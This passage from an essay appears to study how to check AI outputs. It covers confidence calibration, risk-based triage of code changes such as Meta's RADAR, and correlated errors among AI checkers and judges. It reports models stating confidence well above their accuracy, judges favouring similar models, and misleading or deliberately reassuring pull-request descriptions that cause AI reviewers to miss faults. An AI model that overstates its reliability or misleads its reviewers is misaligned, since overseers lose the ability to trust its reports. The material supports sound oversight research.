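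The best two models scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the one person who took the test, at 0.105. Someone who guessed among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would score about 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. So whether a model's stated confidence is useful depends heavily on the model. Some of those five models were reasonably accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to which models' stated confidence is useful.

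### Confident mistakes

Errors the assistant is sure about do the most damage to triage, because they end up in the group that nobody checks. In the example at the start of this section, 10 errors were not flagged. Flagging another 200 outputs would add 1,000 minutes of checking. This could catch most of the 10 errors if the assistant had some doubt about them, but would catch only two or three if it was as confident about them as about the correct outputs.

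Such errors are to be expected when the assistant scores its own answers, since the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also make the score too high. Current models still make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. A user who took the confidence literally would expect about two errors in 100 answers and get about 18. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in ordinary conditions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. None of the models tested declined to answer.

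A model can even be more confident when it is wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to judge an author's age from a piece of writing, and three of them tended to give their wrong answers with more confidence than their right ones. Sending only their low-confidence answers to a person would have sent more of the right answers for review and let more of the wrong ones through. This was a single unusual task, and one of the three was the old GPT-4o, so the pattern may be rare. But a company can't assume that a confidence score that works on one task will work on another. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, and that a precise number can lead users to trust an answer too much.

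Reviewers can estimate how many mistakes the assistant makes with confidence, and so go unflagged, by checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Another remedy is to base the score on something other than the assistant's rating of its own work.

### Risk scores for code changes

Large software companies can send only risky code changes to a person because they keep records of which past changes caused failures. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, trained a model on 2,980 past changes at Amazon Prime Video, 5% of which had caused an incident. The model used features such as the code's complexity and whether the change broke style rules. They also showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 six examples and asked it to pick out the risky changes directly. The table converts their results to 1,000 changes, 50 of them risky.

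| | Changes flagged | Risky changes among them | Risk rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past incidents | 43 | 39 | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 248 | 39 | 1.5% |

Both caught about the same number of risky changes, but Claude flagged nearly six times as many changes to do it. Code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed, so sending a reviewer only the longest changes would be a poor way to triage. These results come from past data, and the training data may have included changes made after the ones in the test, an advantage the model wouldn't have in real use.

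Meta has used risk scores in production for longer. It first aimed to relax code freezes, periods when a company blocks all changes to avoid an outage. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a simple statistical model ranked 19% of the changes that caused severe incidents among the riskiest 5% of all changes, 28% among the riskiest 10% and 85% in the riskiest half. Versions based on language models raised these figures to about 26%, 42% and 89%, which still left about one in nine of these changes in the lower-risk half. Meta (2025) says the scores let it release more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024, with minimal impact on its services.

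Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review, something that the company with the doubling target had only begun to try. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. For most AI-written changes, it works in four steps:

1. Rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting, and sources of AI-written changes with a poor record. Some sources must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.
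2. The change must have a low enough risk score. The limit is the safest 50% of changes for the most trusted AI sources and the safest 20% for others. For changes written by people, it is normally the safest 5%.
3. An AI reviewer must find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
4. The change must pass automatic tests.

Anything that fails goes to a person. RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, the ones RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate, and developers later undid them a third as often. Their median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed.

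RADAR's incident rate is low, but it handles changes that Meta selected because they looked safe, and these would probably have caused few incidents with human review too. The comparison is good evidence that the selection works, but weaker evidence that skipping human review does no harm. When Meta raised one risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, it saw no loss of safety, but other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Meta could measure what human review adds by having people review a random sample of the changes RADAR approves.

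## Using other models as checkers

A second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first, because the two were trained on much of the same text. An extreme case of this problem is the man in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. A second model is a better check than another copy of the paper, which would contain all the same mistakes.

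Asking one model the same question many times is the least independent way to check its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that students had collected by asking a model each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard for it, but there was little sign of that difficulty in how consistently it answered.

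Suppose two checkers each miss a share $m$ of errors. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent and 5.5% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. In the correlated case, the second checker catches only 45% of the errors that the first one missed, instead of 90%.

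The formula also applies to two models that answer the same question, with $m$ as each model's error rate. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of multiple-choice questions with four options. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, only 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that figure is 3.7%, about nine times as high. Agreement is still a good sign, since either model alone is wrong 10% of the time. In that case, the models would disagree on 11% of the questions, including two thirds of those the first model gets wrong, so disagreement could be useful for triage.

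### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method is very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

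Working from one specification, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar readings showed a missile that should be intercepted. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

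About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The students had found the same part of the problem difficult, so they made the same mistakes without copying from each other.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points, but the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.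 The mistake occurred in all three languages and with agents from several developers.

Even so, combining programs helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of its group could usually outvote. Voting did not remove mistakes that most of a group shared. The groups that failed at all did so on an average of about 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. A vote among models should likewise remove a mistake that only one of them makes and keep a mistake that most of them make.

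### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

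Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Human candidates also tend to pick the same wrong answers. But whatever its cause, a shared mistake will mislead anyone who takes agreement as a sign of truth.

That measure only covers questions that both models get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models on all questions, allowing for the fact that accurate models agree often because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, is

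$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}},$$

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It is 0 for models that agree no more than this and rises toward 1 as their mistakes become more alike. Across 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their measure.

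A model that judges others' answers tends to favour models that resemble it. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges still favoured similar models after adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged. One cause is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

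More recent models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When a leading model was paired with a small open model, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07, but the small models were right 66% of the time.

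These averages give a rough idea of what a second judge adds. For judges with different error rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

$$m_1m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Suppose the first judge is wrong on 80 out of 1,000 pairs, and the second objects whenever it would have chosen differently.

| Second judge | Wrong choices it objects to | Right choices it objects to |
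|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 74 | 74 |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches more errors than the leading model because its mistakes are so different, but it also raises nearly ten times as many false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to settle each objection, the leading model's objections take about 5 hours and the small model's about 29. The small model therefore adds roughly two hours of work for each extra error it finds, so it is the better checker only when catching an error is worth more than two hours of a person's time.

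### Different developers, sizes and prompts

Choosing a checker from another developer helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

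In that experiment, a second stage helped most when its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced. Mixing a large model with a small one produced the biggest difference, partly because one often declined to decide and the other rarely did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, advises measuring the correlation between models' errors instead of inferring it from who developed them. The experiment supports this advice, though it covered only six arrangements of models.

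Rewording a prompt doesn't reliably make models' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked small models either to compare two responses directly or to rate each one first, and the choice had no effect on how correlated their errors were on the main set of questions. Prompts that assign different jobs look more promising. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that a set of specialised prompts, each covering a narrow part of the checking, brought smaller open models close to the level of the leading ones. The smaller models apparently had enough mathematical knowledge to find many of the errors, but needed prompts that specified where to look.

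### More models or a better one

Adding more judges soon stops helping. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation $r$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation of 0.39 made them worth 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when unanimous. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible readings.

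Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a large group of models fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that pairwise correlations would suggest. Voting among these models could not solve those 17 problems, because none of the models produced the right answer.

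A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so when the weaker models outvoted the best one, they often shared a mistake. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a lone dissenter sometimes had the right answer. When models disagree, asking a person is therefore more useful than taking a vote.

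In Lijo's comparison, having a small model draft and a larger model review cost 2.2 times as much as using the larger model alone, and the review caught nothing extra. It is therefore worth checking the price of a better first model before paying for a second.

A model that decides when to check may pay for checks that aren't worth the price. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models simulated tasks with an unreliable partner and stated the price of every check and every failure. In 32 of the tasks, the best policy was not to pay for a test first, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the models spent 0.30 on a test that reduced the expected loss by less than 0.05. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 97% of all tasks, so excessive checking isn't inevitable, but a company that leaves the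 decision to a model should test how that model decides.

### How well AI reviewers find mistakes

Software teams already use AI reviewers on a large scale. At one company, they covered 84% of pull requests. Measuring how many errors such reviewers catch requires knowing where the errors are. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts.

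Two reviews by the same Claude model, in fresh sessions, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7%, which still left more than two in five undetected. The gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair.

False alarms were common too. The fresh-session Claude reviews scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. That score is probably too low, because a reviewer lost points for reporting a real flaw that wasn't on the list of planted ones. The records of Claude's reviews are also incomplete, and Song discarded one set because its origin was uncertain. Newer models probably find more errors, but these results are a reason to doubt that code is free of errors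 when an AI review finds none.

In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the errors, so studies usually count how often developers act on comments. Umut Cihan and colleagues (2025) followed an AI reviewer at one company and found that developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. A developer can resolve a comment by fixing a serious fault, changing a variable name or just closing the discussion, so 73.8% isn't the share of comments that identified real defects. The increase in closing time comes from a before-and-after comparison and may partly reflect other changes, but it fits the point about false alarms, since someone has to read and answer every comment.

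Information attached to code can also mislead AI reviewers. Lijo cites an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) in which misleading information made AI reviewers miss faults. Removing the information restored their performance, but warning them about it did not. A pull request's description can mislead reviewers in this way, and the assistant that wrote the code often writes the description too. If the assistant misunderstood the task, it will describe its misunderstanding as the plan. An attacker could also deliberately write a reassuring description.

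Without a description of what the code is for, however, a reviewer can't tell whether it does the right thing. In Song's experiment, hiding the original request slightly improved the scores of two weaker reviewers and made almost no difference to the strongest. A reviewer could first read the code alone and record any faults, then compare it with the request. The request should come from the person who made it, since the assistant's summary may already contain the mistake.

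### Making a checker more independent

The easiest step is to hide the assistant's answer from the checker, as in a hospital's independent double check, so that the checker can't just agree with it. In an early trial that Song describes, later models in a chain could see earlier models' conclusions and only confirmed them. However, the models that Kim and colleagues studied hadn't seen one another's answers but still made the same mistakes. Hiding the answer can't remove errors that come from similar training or from a confusing question.

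A checking model is more useful when it has different evidence from the model that wrote the output. If it only reads a company brief and judges whether the revenue figure sounds right, it relies on the same general knowledge as the model that wrote the brief. Looking up the figure in the company's filing can reveal an error that both models would otherwise have missed. Both could still misread the same table in the filing, so it is better for the checker to use a second source, such as the company's machine-readable accounts.

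A computer can check code by running it, and the result doesn't depend on whether the code looks plausible to a model. This removes the main reason for two models to be wrong together. If the assistant wrote the tests, they may still reflect its misunderstanding of the task. Random tests avoid this if the right results are known, but they can easily miss a rare fault. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a program that failed on 419 of the million inputs had a 92% chance of passing the 200 entry tests.

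A proof checker such as Lean is even more independent, since it isn't trained on the model's data. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. A second model can help by translating the statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original request, so that a person can compare the translation with the request. When nobody can prove a whole output correct, a program can still check parts of it, such as the sums in a financial brief or the dose limits in a prescription, and a model or a person can check the rest.

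### Who checks the checker

A checker's verdict could also be wrong, so if every output needs an independent check, the verdict needs one too, and so does the verdict on that verdict. Liu and colleagues, in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, object that when one AI system evaluates another, nothing outside the systems establishes what is true. A checker that has only been compared with other models has not been independently tested.

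The usual reply is that a person can test the checker once and then use it many times. Planted errors can measure a model's miss rate just as they do a person's. Preparing 300 errors at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, or 18 seconds per output if the model then checks 10,000 outputs.

Testing a checker on planted errors is also much quicker than measuring how many real errors it misses. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, someone would have to examine about 30,000 outputs to collect 300 real errors. But a checker that misses 10% of planted errors could miss 40% of the assistant's own if the two models have the same weaknesses. A company can reduce this risk by also testing the checker on every real error that random checks or customers find, though this will still leave out the errors that nobody has noticed.

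The reply also assumes that the checker and the assistant stay the same. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring their correlation again whenever either model changes. This is fairly quick for a new checker, which can be tested automatically on saved errors. But a new assistant makes new kinds of error, and someone has to find some of them before they can be added to the test.

For the most dangerous errors, no feasible test is large enough to show that an assistant and its checker fail together rarely enough. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. The same difficulty applies here. By the rule of three, showing that the assistant and checker both fail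 on fewer than one output in ten million would take about 30 million outputs without a joint failure. Multiplying their separate error rates would require far fewer outputs, but it assumes that their failures are independent, which the test was supposed to establish.
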